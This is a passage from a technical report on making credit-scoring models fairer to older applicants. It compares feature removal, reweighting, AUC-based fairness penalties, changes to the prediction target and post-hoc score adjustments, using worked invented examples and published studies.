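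| Change | Average prediction for seniors, account example (90% repay) | Average prediction for seniors, job example (95% repay) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.75% | 90% |
| Delete the feature, or hold it at its average | 88.5% | 91.7% |
| Add the missing feature (age or retirement) | 90% | 95% |
| Estimate with age, score everyone at one age | 91.5% | 88.3% |

Deleting a feature helps seniors only if the feature was lowering their scores. In the Federal Reserve study's group with several accounts and no serious default, removing the average age of accounts and re-estimating the model lowered seniors' scores by about six percentile points relative to people under 30. This loss was far larger than seniors' gain from the age-neutral weights.

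*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* describes a method that could lead a lender into this mistake. It measures how strongly a model's features predict a protected trait and selects the model with the lowest total. Applied to age, it would heavily penalize features that measure the length of a credit history, which had the closest correlation with age in the Federal Reserve data, even though these features mostly raise seniors' scores.

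Adding the missing feature gives accurate predictions in both examples. In the job example, the lender could ask applicants whether they are retired and use time in a job only for those who still work. This is better than adding age, because some 70-year-olds have jobs and some people retire at 58. In the account example, adding age means taking three points off every 70-year-old, which US law forbids.

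Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed the method in the last row. The lender includes the protected trait when estimating the model, so that the other features do not absorb its effect, and then scores all applicants as if they had the same value for that trait. This keeps more accuracy than banning every feature that correlates with the trait. The Federal Reserve similarly found that using age-neutral weights for account age would reduce predictive power less than deleting the feature.

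The method can still harm seniors. In the job example, the age-blind model subtracts five points for not having a job. A model that includes age subtracts ten, which is the true difference among people under 62. Scoring everyone at one age then takes the full ten points off retired seniors, although being out of work does not make them riskier. Their predicted repayment rate falls from 90% to 88.3%, further below their actual rate of 95%.

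The method removes the influence of age on the other weights, but it isn't designed to match each age group's scores to its actual risk. A lender should therefore first check whether seniors repay more or less often than their scores predict. If they repay more often, scoring everyone at one age ignores the difference in repayment that the lender needs to account for.

### Finding the responsible features

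Hurlin and colleagues developed a way to find features that contribute to a gap. They give every applicant the same value for one feature, leave the rest of the model unchanged and repeat a statistical test of fairness. If the gap is no longer significant at some value, the feature is a candidate for correction. A lender can then use that value for everyone when it scores new applicants. Hurlin and colleagues call this *neutralising* the feature.

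They demonstrated this on the German credit data with gender as the protected trait. A decision tree that did not use gender had an AUC of 0.839 but approved men and women at significantly different rates (*p* = 0.02). The six candidate features were the loan's length and purpose, the applicant's credit history, savings and bank account status, and whether the applicant had a telephone. Having a telephone was only weakly related to gender or default, so a lender that checked only correlations would probably have overlooked it.

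| Change to the German model | AUC | Approval gap still significant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | Yes |
| Delete account status and retrain | 0.673 | No |
| Delete loan length and retrain | 0.802 | No |
| Neutralise telephone, without retraining | 0.833 | No |

Deleting credit history, loan purpose or savings and then retraining the model did not remove the gap. A retrained model can give more weight to features correlated with the deleted one, which preserves much of its influence. For example, if a lender deletes time in a job, the new model could give more weight to having wage income, and retired applicants would be no better off. Neutralising a feature avoids this because the other weights do not change.

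The German results are optimistic because Hurlin and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same 1,000 loans. They used separate test data for 25,983 Taiwanese card clients. In that data, neutralising the amount of a previous payment removed a significant gender gap and lowered the AUC only from 0.770 to 0.767. In the German data, the neutralised models raised the cost of wrong decisions by 11.5% to 14.5% on average, though neutralising the loan's purpose lowered it by 9%.

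The method also tries many features and values to find ones that make the gap no longer statistically significant, and some will pass by chance. A lender that uses it for seniors should confirm the result on later loans, report the size of the remaining gap, and test the approval rate among people who repay as well as the overall rate.

Neutralising a feature can correct the predictions for one group but make them wrong for another. If the lender in the job example treats everyone as employed, retired seniors get the correct prediction of 95%, but unemployed people also get 95%, even though only 85% of them repay.

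### Using group membership to correct a score

Sometimes a group repays more or less than predicted, and no available feature explains the difference. Leaving out group membership then makes the group's scores less accurate. For example, when Coots and colleagues added gender and race to their model of fintech loans, its errors for women and Black borrowers disappeared.

They compared people who paid the same interest rate to check whether the platform's own model made the same errors. Among these borrowers, women defaulted slightly less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than white borrowers, which suggests that the model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. They estimated that correcting the scores would raise average interest rates by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, with little change for other groups. Differences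 in how people shopped for loans did not explain the pattern.

The reasoning applies to age too. If seniors repay more often than younger people with the same score, adding age as a feature can correct the error. This is easier for age than for race or gender, because lenders usually know applicants' exact ages, whereas Coots and colleagues had to infer race and gender from names and addresses. An outside auditor can also use the interest rate comparison if the lender sets rates mainly by score. It would work less well for mortgages, whose rates also depend on the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

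Coots and colleagues did not study age, so the direction of the error they found cannot be assumed to apply to seniors. The account and job examples show that the error could be in either direction. Age also changes gradually, so a single correction for everyone over 62 could be right on average but wrong for both a 63-year-old and an 85-year-old. Because the model learns only from approved borrowers, it may not give the right correction for seniors the lender has been refusing.

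### When the records contain too little information

Changing a model's weights cannot separate two applicants with identical records. If a safe senior and a risky senior both have a single old card and no recent loans, any model that uses only these facts gives them the same score, and adding their ages does not help if they are both 70.

Sparse records also pull scores towards the average. A lender that knows how reliable a record is can combine it with what it knows about applicants in general:

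estimate = *w* × value suggested by the record + (1 − *w*) × average for all applicants

The weight *w* is close to 1 for a reliable record and close to 0 for an uninformative one. Suppose the average score is 700 and two applicants each have a record that indicates 780. The applicant whose record has a weight of 0.8 gets an estimate of 764, while the one with a sparser record, weighted at 0.4, gets only 732. If the cut-off is 750, the lender refuses the second applicant, who may be just as safe as the first. The same effect helps risky applicants, since a record that indicates 620 leads to an estimate of 636 with a weight of 0.8 and 668 with a weight of 0.4.

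Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem with credit records for 50 million Americans. For mortgage applicants whom lenders had refused, they checked whether the person later defaulted on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. A widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, had an AUC 7% lower for applicants from racial and ethnic minorities than for others, and 9% lower for those with low incomes.

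They then tested whether better use of the same records would close these gaps. Using data on 364,979 applicants and up to 219 features, they trained separate models for each group and gave smaller groups more weight in training. Neither change narrowed the gaps much, with either logistic regression or more flexible methods.

Differences in the records themselves explained about half of the gaps. Disadvantaged groups more often had few accounts, and the score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making the score equally precise for all groups would reduce differences in mortgage approval rates by up to half.

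A better model may still help before a lender looks for new data. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute their model's greater accuracy for young, low-income and minority borrowers to its better performance with low-quality data. The two studies are compatible, because a better model can make better use of sparse records and still predict less accurately for people who have them. However, the gains in Albanesi and Vamossy's study went to young borrowers, not seniors.

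Sparse records are probably a problem for a minority of seniors. In the Federal Reserve data, about 7% of scored people aged 62 and over had two accounts or fewer, compared with 21% of people under 30 and 4% of those aged 50 to 61. These figures are uncertain because age was unknown for 43% of people with that few accounts. They also leave out anyone whose record was too sparse for a score.

For these seniors, useful new data might include savings, regular pension payments, rent and household bills. The Federal Reserve suggested adding rent and other recurring payments to credit records, mainly to help recent immigrants. But extra data do not always help. The gaps in accuracy did not shrink when Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which traditional credit bureaus often miss.

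A lender can test new data before using it to make decisions. It could ask a sample of existing customers, including many seniors with few accounts, for permission to use their bank records from before they borrowed. If these records do not help distinguish seniors who repaid from seniors who defaulted, collecting them from every applicant would reduce applicants' privacy without making the scores more accurate.

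## Retraining the model

A lender can retrain a model on the same features and still get different scores. It can change how much weight each past borrower gets, what the training optimizes, or which outcome the model predicts.

### Giving some borrowers more weight

Training minimizes the model's total error over past borrowers. If seniors are a tenth of the borrowers, they contribute roughly a tenth of the error, so the model mainly fits younger people. Reweighting multiplies each person's error by a chosen number.

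The earlier example about time in a job shows the effect this can have. Of 100 unemployed people under 62, 85 repay, and of 100 retired seniors, 95 do. A model given only whether someone has a job predicts a 90% repayment rate for both groups. The table also includes the 100 workers in that example, 95 of whom repay.

| Borrowers | Number | Weights that equalise repayment rates | Weights that count seniors four times |
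|---|---|---|---|
| Under 62, repaid | 180 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Under 62, defaulted | 20 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Senior, repaid | 95 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Senior, defaulted | 5 | 1.67 | 4 |
| Prediction for people without a job | | 89.5% | 93% |

The weights in the third column make age and repayment unrelated in the training data. Of the 300 people, 275 repay, or 91.7%. If seniors repaid at that rate, there would be 91.7 senior repayers instead of 95, so each senior repayer gets a weight of 91.7/95, or 0.96. This scheme is meant to help a group with a poor record. Here it slightly lowers the seniors' prediction, because they repay more often than average and the weights cancel that advantage. At the invented lender with bell-curve scores, both age groups repay equally often, so every weight would be 1 and the large gap would remain.

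Counting each senior four times works better for the seniors, raising their predicted repayment rate to 93%. But the unemployed people also get a prediction of 93%, and only 85% of them repay. The weights change whose errors count most, but they do not help the model tell the two groups apart. This may be why Blattner and Nelson found that extra weight for smaller groups hardly narrowed the gaps in accuracy. Reweighting also adds no information. If five senior defaulters are each counted four times, the model still has only five people to learn from, and an unusual one among them has four times the influence.

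### Penalising the gap

Training can also target the gap directly. Vogel and colleagues propose an objective that rewards a high AUC and subtracts a penalty for unfairness. With the cross-group AUC as the measure of unfairness, the training maximises

AUC − λ × |AUC(senior, younger) − AUC(younger, senior)|

The repayer's age group again comes first in each bracket. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is zero or more, and the lender chooses it.

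This formula is hard to maximise directly. Training usually changes the model's weights a little at a time in the direction that improves the objective. But the AUC counts correctly ranked pairs, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order. The count stays flat until two people swap places, then jumps, so training has no direction to follow.

Vogel and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth curve. If a repayer scores *d* points above a defaulter, the pair contributes 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)) instead of 1 or 0. A lead of 2 contributes 0.88, a lead of 0.1 contributes 0.52, and a deficit of 0.1 contributes 0.48, so even small improvements change the result. However, the smooth version can also change when the ranking does not. Widening a lead from 0.1 to 2 raises a pair's contribution by 0.36, although the repayer was already ahead. A lender should therefore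 check the final gap using the original count.

The choice of λ matters. The table compares two of the earlier versions of the invented lender, one where the model separates senior repayers from senior defaulters very well and one where it gives both groups the same average score.

| Invented model | Senior repayer beats younger defaulter | AUC | Cross-group gap | Objective, λ = 0 | Objective, λ = 0.25 | Objective, λ = 1 |
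|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks seniors well | 82% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Ranks seniors at random | 68% | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Once λ exceeds about 0.35, the model that ranks seniors at random scores better on the objective, even though it is worse for senior repayers by either measure. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two cross-group AUCs, so training can reduce the penalty by lowering the higher AUC. A model that closed the gap and also ranked seniors well would beat both models, but it may not be possible to train one with the available features.

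*Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* uses a cap instead of the penalty. The lender sets the largest gap it will accept, such as 0.02, and training maximises AUC within that limit. A cap is easier to explain to a manager or regulator than a value of λ. The paper also deals with the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of borrowers. A sample of 11,400 repayers and 600 defaulters has 6.8 million pairs. With a squared loss, the total over all pairs depends only on the average and spread of each group's scores, so the computer can process one borrower at a time. But a squared loss also penalises a repayer for being too far ahead of a defaulter.

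### Constraints at the cut-offs that matter

Closing the gap in AUCs can create one at the cut-off. Vogel and colleagues tested the penalty on bank marketing data, to predict which customers would open a term deposit. They compared customers aged 25 to 60 with everyone else, which again put the young and the old in one group. The penalty reduced the cross-group gap from 0.13 to 0.05, while the AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.93.

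The result looks much worse among the highest scores. At the cut-off that a quarter of the young and old customers who opened a deposit would pass, the share of 25-to-60-year-old depositors who passed differed from a quarter by 4 percentage points before the correction. Afterwards it differed by 37 points, which means about 62% of them passed.

Vogel and colleagues instead propose penalising gaps at chosen points on the ROC curves. Requiring equality at every cut-off would usually ruin the ranking. At the cut-off where the invented lender approves 79% of younger repayers, it approves only 44% of senior repayers, and a constraint at this point penalises that difference directly. A lender whose cut-off moves with the economy could add constraints where it would approve 70%, 75% and 85% of younger repayers, and similar constraints for defaulters. Vogel and colleagues proved that small gaps at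 these points also limit the gaps at the points in between, provided the chosen points are close together and the score distributions have no flat or very steep parts.

This worked well in the German credit data, divided by gender. At the cut-off that a quarter of one sex's repayers passed, the gap in pass rates between men and women who repaid fell from 20 points to 1, and the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.75. However, the test set had only 300 people, and the ordinary AUC penalty did almost as well, with a gap of 2 points. In the bank marketing data, the constraints reduced the gap among people who did not open a deposit from 18 points to 5, but increased it among those who did from 4 points to 21. The AUC fell to 0.91. Even a constraint at the right point does not guarantee a small gap at that point on new data.

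### Raising the worst kind of pair

Yang and colleagues' *minimax* method trains the model to raise whichever of the four AUCs is lowest, so it doesn't reward a model for making a group worse off. By this standard, the better of the two models in the table above is the one that ranks seniors well, because its lowest AUC is 0.82 and the other's is 0.50.

The training alternates between two steps:

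1. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted total of the errors for the four kinds of pair. At the start, each kind's weight is its share of all pairs.
2. Multiply each weight by e^(step size × that kind's current error), then rescale the four weights so that they add up to 1.

At the invented lender, pairs of a senior repayer and a younger defaulter start with a weight of 9%. The model misranks 40% of them, compared with 18% of pairs of two younger people. With a step size of 1 and unchanged scores, ten rounds would raise their weight to 48%. In practice the scores improve between rounds, so the weight grows more slowly and then shifts to whichever kind of pair the model now misranks most often.

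For each small batch of training data, Yang and colleagues sample separately from each combination of age group and outcome. This would matter for seniors because only 0.5% of the invented lender's applicants are senior defaulters, so about 60% of random batches of 100 would contain none.

On the Taiwanese default data, divided by gender, the minimax method reached an AUC of 0.767, and the lowest of the four AUCs was 96.8% of the highest. Penalizing the cross-group gap gave an AUC of 0.763 and a lowest-to-highest ratio of 95.2%. The minimax method's advantage is small, since these are averages over 25 runs and the 95.2% figure varied by about 2 points between runs. A third method, which forced all four AUCs to be equal, achieved similar fairness on the four datasets but usually lost more overall accuracy.

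In a test with synthetic data, the method improved the ranking of one group partly by lowering the scores of the other group's positives. Yang and colleagues consider this acceptable because those scores were already high. A lender would need to check how many of those people fell below the cut-off. The method can also waste effort if seniors' records contain too little information, because training keeps adding weight to pairs that no model could rank well.

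### Two tests on credit data

Two studies from 2026 tested fairness penalties on loan data. Both show that a moderate penalty can be cheap and a strong one destructive.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues used eight public credit datasets, ranging from 1,000 to 233,154 borrowers. Their model, findr, adds a neural network to a logistic regression. The network is restricted to patterns that the regression cannot express, so the regression's weights keep their usual meaning. They compared findr with an ordinary logistic regression and an ordinary neural network, trained each with a range of penalty weights, and repeated every run ten times.

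Their penalty compares the two age groups' entire score distributions, separately for repayers and defaulters. It matches the groups' scores percentile by percentile and averages the differences, a measure called the *Wasserstein distance*. At the invented lender, the seniors' distributions have the same shape as the younger applicants' but lie 0.93 lower for repayers and 0.83 lower for defaulters, so the penalty would be 0.93 + 0.83 = 1.76. The lender does not have to choose a cut-off in advance, which helps if it expects to change the cut-off later.

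With a penalty weight of 0.1, findr's AUC stayed at 0.774 on the Taiwanese data and fell from 0.850 to 0.849 on Give Me Some Credit. With a weight of 1, it fell to 0.665 on the Taiwanese data. On a set of vehicle loans, it fell from 0.641 without a penalty to 0.611 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.513 with a weight of 1. The ordinary neural network had an AUC of 0.500, no better than chance, on the vehicle loans with a weight of 0.1. A model that gives everyone the same score has no gap between groups, so a strong penalty pushes training towards that solution.

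The loss in the quality of the predicted probabilities did not depend only on the size of the original gap. In one dataset the gap was already small, yet removing the rest of it caused one of the largest losses. Results were also unstable in the two smallest datasets, probably because the penalty relied on very few people in some combinations of age and outcome.

In a simulation in the same study, one feature had different average values in the two groups. A stronger penalty shrank that feature's weight towards zero and changed the other weights less. Retraining can therefore have much the same effect as deleting a feature. If the feature helps seniors, such as the age of their accounts, this could lower their scores.

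*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* reports a test on the Give Me Some Credit data. The researchers trained a support vector machine on 120,000 records at a time and tested it on the other 30,000, until every record had been in a test set once. They used age to calculate the penalty during training, but the finished model can score people without it. The gap is again the difference between age groups in the share of defaulters the model flags.

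| Penalty weight | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.489 |

At a weight of 0.9, the average cost of wrong decisions was 0.0399, almost the same as the 0.0401 without a penalty. Above 1.1, both the cost and the gap rose because training uses smooth formulas in place of the real counts. In these formulas, the part that rewards accuracy has a limited effect on the scores, while the effect of the fairness part grows with the penalty weight. Once the fairness part outweighs the accuracy part, the scores keep moving after the gap has closed, and here the estimated default risk of the under-25s kept rising. A logistic regression reached its smallest gap, 0.0051, at a weight of only 0.4, so a lender cannot copy a good weight from one model to another.

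The gap of 0.0015 is imprecise because only about 217 of the defaulters were under 25. If the model flags about 36% of them, the share of all defaulters it flagged without a penalty, chance alone could move that figure by 6 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also picked the best weight using the same test results they reported, which makes the remaining gap look smaller than it would be on new loans.

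Neither study tests a correction for seniors, because both split borrowers at about 25. The penalties could have made seniors better or worse off without affecting the reported results.

### Changing the outcome the model predicts

All these methods assume that the model predicts the right outcome. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this assumption can matter a great deal for older applicants. The study covers a high-cost consumer lender in the United Kingdom, where employees called loan examiners approved or refused applications. The lender assigned applications to examiners almost at random, and some examiners were stricter than others.

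This makes it possible to measure the profit on borrowers whom only the more lenient examiners approve. Suppose a strict examiner approves 60 of every 100 older applicants and earns the lender £6,000 from them, while a lenient one approves 70 and earns £7,000. The two see similar applicants, so the ten extra borrowers bring in £100 each. If the younger borrowers whom only the lenient examiner approves bring in £20 each, the lender is holding older applicants to a stricter standard and could earn more by approving more of them and fewer younger ones.

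Dobbie and colleagues found significant bias against older applicants using the lender's preferred measure of long-run profit, but none using the short-run measure by which the lender judged its examiners. The examiners seem to have done what the lender rewarded them for. They were stricter with applicants who were short of ready cash, and this affected older people more.

In the 2018 working paper, Dobbie and colleagues concluded that a decision rule based on machine learning predictions of long-run profit could both raise profits and eliminate the bias. The abstract of the published version does not mention this result. They measured bias in human decisions, so the study does not show that a scoring model had the same fault. But a lender that trains a model on a short-run outcome gives it the same kind of target the examiners had.

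An invented example shows how the target can create a gap. Of 100 younger and 100 senior borrowers:

| Outcome | Younger borrowers | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment in the first three months | 90 | 84 |
| Repaid in full within two years | 84 | 90 |

Some of the seniors pay late at first because their pensions arrive a few days after the payment is due, but they soon catch up. Some of the younger borrowers lose their jobs in the second year. A calibrated model trained on early payment scores seniors six points lower on average, and one trained on final repayment scores them six points higher. If the lender tested the first model only against early payment, it would find accurate predictions for both groups. It would have to compare the scores with final repayment to see that they were misleading.

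Retraining the model to predict long-run profit does not always make it fairer. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 78-year-old are equally likely to repay, and each repaid loan earns the lender £100. If the 30-year-old is likely to take six loans and the 78-year-old is likely to take two, a model trained on total profit will rank the 78-year-old far lower. Older borrowers who repay early could also look unprofitable because they pay less interest. And a high-cost lender may earn more from a borrower who struggles and keeps borrowing than from one who repays on time, so a profitable approval can still harm the applicant.

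For a lender worried about refusing seniors who would repay, full repayment is therefore a better target than early lateness or lifetime profit. Its main drawback is that a model predicting repayment over two years can learn only from loans at least two years old, made when the economy and the applicants may have been different. As a compromise, the lender can count people as defaulters only if they fall 90 days behind, which leaves out brief delays caused by the date of a pension payment.

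### Few seniors, new data and other age bands

The methods that adjust the objective all need enough people in each combination of age and outcome. In the earlier sample of 12,000 applicants, only 60 are seniors who default. Vogel and colleagues set aside 40% of their training data to check the gap and adjust the penalty as they went. The same split would leave this lender with 36 senior defaulters for training and 24 for checking.

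Vogel and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible one. If the smallest combination's share of the data is halved, the limit roughly quadruples, and the lender would need about 16 times as many loans to bring it back down. Real results may be much better than this worst case, but the limit shows why a method that works for gender may fail for seniors. Defaulters include many men and many women, but they may not include many seniors.

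With so few seniors in the data, training can close a gap that exists only by chance, or fit those seniors so closely that the gap returns with new applicants. The lender can reduce this risk by choosing the penalty weight on one set of loans and measuring the result on a later, unused set. If the lender tries more weights after seeing that result, the later loans are no longer a fair test.

A correction for seniors as a whole can also help some of them much less than others. Suppose 70% of the invented lender's senior repayers are aged 62 to 74 and the rest are 75 or over. The lender approves 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 44% overall. After retraining, it approves 95% of the first group and 42% of the second. The overall rate for senior repayers is now 79%, the same as for younger repayers, so the measured gap is zero. But the difference between the two senior groups has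 grown from 20 percentage points to 53.

People just under 62 can lose out too. If the lender wants to make the same number of loans as before, each additional senior it approves displaces someone else, and the penalty does not control who that is, so it could be a 60-year-old with a similar record. The lender can include several age bands in the penalty to prevent this, but each band then has fewer defaulters, which makes its gap harder to measure.

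## Adjusting the scores after training

A post-hoc adjustment changes the scores or cut-offs of a finished model. A lender that buys its scores from another company may have no other option, because it cannot retrain the model. The adjustment can take four forms:

- *Recalibration* works out, separately for each age group, what repayment rate each score stands for.
- A *score transformation* applies a formula to one group's scores, such as adding a fixed number of points.
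- *Reordering* merges the groups' rankings in a new way but keeps the order inside each group.
- *Separate cut-offs* leave the scores alone and approve one group from a lower score.

Recalibration and score transformations normally use a formula in which a higher original score always leads to a higher new one. Seniors therefore stay in the same order relative to each other, and their AUC does not change. Only their ranking relative to younger people can change, so these adjustments cannot help a lender whose model fails to tell safe seniors from risky ones.

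### Adding 0.94 to every senior score

At the invented lender with bell-curve scores, seniors who repay average 0.36 and seniors who default average −0.83. The corresponding averages for younger applicants are 1.29 and 0. Adding 0.94 to every senior's score raises the senior averages to 1.30 and 0.11.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Senior repayer beats younger defaulter | 60% | 82% |
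| Younger repayer beats senior defaulter | 93% | 80% |
| AUC among seniors | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall AUC | 0.810 | 0.817 |
| Senior repayers approved at a cut-off of 0.5 | 44% | 79% |
| Senior defaulters approved at a cut-off of 0.5 | 9% | 35% |

Senior repayers now have almost the same scores as younger ones, and the lender approves 79% of both. One cross-group AUC is 0.82, the same as the AUC among younger applicants, and the other is 0.80, the same as the AUC among seniors. Kallus and Zhou proved that the AUCs always match in this way when an adjustment gives both groups' repayers the same distribution of scores. The two-point gap remains because the model ranks seniors among themselves slightly less well than it ranks younger applicants.

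The adjustment also leads the lender to approve almost four times as many senior defaulters. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many seniors default, which the AUCs do not measure.

### The same shift when seniors are riskier

In the example so far, 5% of each age group default. Suppose instead that 13% of seniors default, while the scores of senior repayers and senior defaulters follow the same bell curves as before. The cross-group AUCs are still 0.60 and 0.93, but the original scores are now about right. Among applicants who score 0.5, 94% repay in both age groups.

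To compare the costs, suppose the lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $1,600 on each default. It breaks even when about 94% of borrowers repay, so 0.5 is the right cut-off for younger applicants. The table shows what adding 0.94 does in a sample that includes 1,200 seniors.

| Effect of the shift | 5% of seniors default | 13% of seniors default |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors scoring 0.5 who repay, before | 98% | 94% |
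| Seniors scoring 0.5 who repay, after | 94% | 84% |
| Additional senior repayers approved | 392 | 359 |
| Additional senior defaulters approved | 15 | 40 |
| Change in profit | About +$15,000 | About −$28,000 |
| Overall AUC | 0.810 to 0.817 | 0.826 to 0.815 |

If 5% of seniors default, the shift corrects an error and the lender gains. If 13% default, the shift miscalibrates the scores. The lender then approves seniors with an 84% chance of repaying while it refuses younger applicants with a 93% chance, and 40 more seniors default. A lender that looked only at the cross-group AUCs would see the same improvement in both cases.

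### Recalibrating each age group

Recalibration can tell the two cases apart because it uses repayment records. A simple version fits one line per age group to the *log-odds* of repaying, the natural logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. With enough data, the invented lender would find these lines:

| Group | Log-odds of repaying |
|---|---|
| Under 62 | 2.11 + 1.29 × score |
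| Seniors, if 5% default | 3.22 + 1.19 × score |
| Seniors, if 13% default | 2.18 + 1.19 × score |

The lender then uses the predicted chance of repaying as the new score. If 5% of seniors default, their line is well above the younger group's, so their scores rise. Both cross-group AUCs become 0.81, even though the lender did not try to equalize them. If 13% default, the two lines are almost the same, and the cross-group AUCs stay at about 0.61 and 0.93. Recalibration removes only the part of a gap that comes from wrong scores. The rest reflects real risk, and fairness criteria conflict over that part.

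The main difficulty is selective labels, meaning that the lender sees repayment outcomes only for applicants it approved. It has made no loans below its cut-off of 0.5, so it must either extend the line into that range or approve some applicants there at random. It may also see very few defaults. If 60 of the 1,200 seniors would default, the lender approves only five or six of those 60.

Recalibration can also widen some gaps between groups. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (*Fairness Theatre*, 2026) built a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programme, and calibrated it separately for domestic and international students. Before calibration, the model wrongly predicted success for 37% of the domestic students who did not complete and 41% of the international ones. Afterwards the figures were 44% and 56%, so the gap grew from about 4 points to more than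 12.

### A logistic formula for one group's scores

Kallus and Zhou tested a transformation that targets the cross-group gap directly. It replaces each score *x* in the disadvantaged group with

1 / (1 + e^(−(α*x* − 2)))

They searched for the value of α (alpha) between 0 and 5 that brought the two cross-group AUCs closest together, and left the other group's scores unchanged. They used four datasets:

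| Data | Group adjusted | Cross-group AUCs after adjustment | Overall AUC before | Overall AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Under 25 | 0.753 and 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Black defendants | 0.724 and 0.716 | 0.743 | 0.730 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | One gender | 0.761 and 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Adult (income) | Black people | 0.895 and 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.902 |

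In the German data, the correction almost closed the original gap between 0.708 and 0.802, partly by making older repayers more likely to rank below young defaulters. The overall AUC fell by 0.019, the largest loss of the four, but the size of this loss is uncertain because the dataset is small. The starting AUC of 0.798 is slightly higher than the component AUCs from the main test allow, so the two sets of figures probably come from different splits of the data.

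The formula can harm young applicants when a lender's cut-off is strict. The best α for the German data was 4.71. If the scores are probabilities, this value raises a young applicant's score of 0.70 to 0.79 but lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.93, and no new score can exceed 0.94. A lender with a cut-off of 0.95 would refuse every applicant under 25, including the safest, even though the cross-group AUCs are nearly equal.

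Kallus and Zhou use the correction to illustrate how much distortion equal cross-group AUCs would require. They do not recommend it for general use, and they doubt that adjusting risk scores is always appropriate.

### Reordering across groups

The logistic correction minimises the gap without regard to overall accuracy, so it can lose more accuracy than necessary. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an example of nine people in which the cross-group gap is 0.75. Two reorderings both reduce the gap to zero, but one has an AUC of 0.56 and the other 0.83.

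Their method, *xOrder*, looks for the better kind of reordering. It works like merging two queues into one:

1. Rank each group by its original scores.
2. Build the combined ranking from the top. At each place, the next person comes from the front of one queue or the other, so nobody overtakes a member of their own group.
3. For each number of people taken from the two queues, keep the ordering with the best value of AUC − λ × cross-group gap, the same objective that Vogel and colleagues use in training.
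4. Turn the final order back into scores. If two seniors now stand between younger people with scores of 0.8 and 0.5, they get 0.7 and 0.6. New seniors get scores in proportion to where their original scores fall among those of past seniors.

When λ is very large, the gap in the data used to build the ranking is at most one divided by the number of repayers in the smaller group. With 1,140 senior repayers, this limit is less than 0.001. The gap can still be larger among new applicants.

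Cui and colleagues tested xOrder on the COMPAS, Adult and Framingham data and on two sets of intensive care records, repeating each test ten times. When the gaps were similar, xOrder's AUC was about as high as the other methods' or higher. The logistic correction matched xOrder's small gaps with a linear model, but not with a boosted model on the Adult and COMPAS data. In those two cases, the boosted model's scores were distributed differently in the training and test data, and the correction's formula worked less well on the test data. None of the tests used credit data or split people by age.

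McConvey and colleagues rejected xOrder for their student records, partly because the method handled only two groups and they had more than two age groups. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2023) extend the original version to several groups in *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment*. They also point out that a lender with several age bands may have no single most advantaged group. Band A can tend to outrank band B, and B can outrank C, while C outranks A.

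McConvey and colleagues also estimated that comparing all their domestic and international students would take months of computing and over 100 gigabytes of memory. The work grows with the product of the two group sizes. Their groups of 97,599 and 70,951 students form about 6.9 billion pairs. A lender with 10,800 younger applicants and 1,200 seniors would have only about 13 million, so computing time may not be an obstacle.

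### Moving only the top scores

Liu and colleagues' FairPOT method adjusts scores for only a chosen share of the disadvantaged group, starting with the highest scorers. Each person in that share gets the score at the same percentile in the other group. For example, a senior who scores higher than 90% of seniors gets the score that is higher than 90% of younger applicants' scores. Everyone else keeps their original score.

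A lender wants to raise the scores of people who will repay but does not yet know who they are, so its best guess is those with the highest scores. Adjusting everyone's scores would give both groups the same distribution of scores, and so the same approval rate at every cut-off, even if one group were riskier.

Liu and colleagues compared shares from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points, on one synthetic dataset and three real ones. With a boosted-tree model, FairPOT had a higher AUC at every gap size than xOrder, the logistic correction and full matching of the two distributions in three of the datasets, including bank marketing records. In the fourth, which concerns autism diagnoses, full matching reached a smaller gap but lost much more accuracy. On the bank data, FairPOT took 54 seconds and xOrder took 277.

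These results are hard to apply to older borrowers. The bank data concern term deposits, not loans. Liu and colleagues also split customers at age 25 and treated the older group as disadvantaged, because 11% of its members opened a deposit, compared with 26% of the younger group.

The design has a more basic weakness for refused seniors. With a cut-off of 0.5, the invented lender already approves 43% of seniors. If it adjusted only the top-scoring 40% of seniors, it would narrow the measured gap without approving anyone else. If it adjusted the top 60%, the last senior in that group would see their score rise from 0.05 to 0.98 and get a loan, while the next senior, whose original score was almost identical, would get no adjustment and be refused.

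Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, moving the advantaged group's scores towards the disadvantaged group's. This made almost no difference to the AUC or the gap, but the direction would matter a great deal to applicants if the cut-off stayed the same. Adding 0.94 to seniors' scores raises the approval rate for senior repayers to 79%, whereas subtracting 0.94 from everyone else's lowers the rate for younger repayers to 44%.

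### Separate cut-offs for lower-income areas

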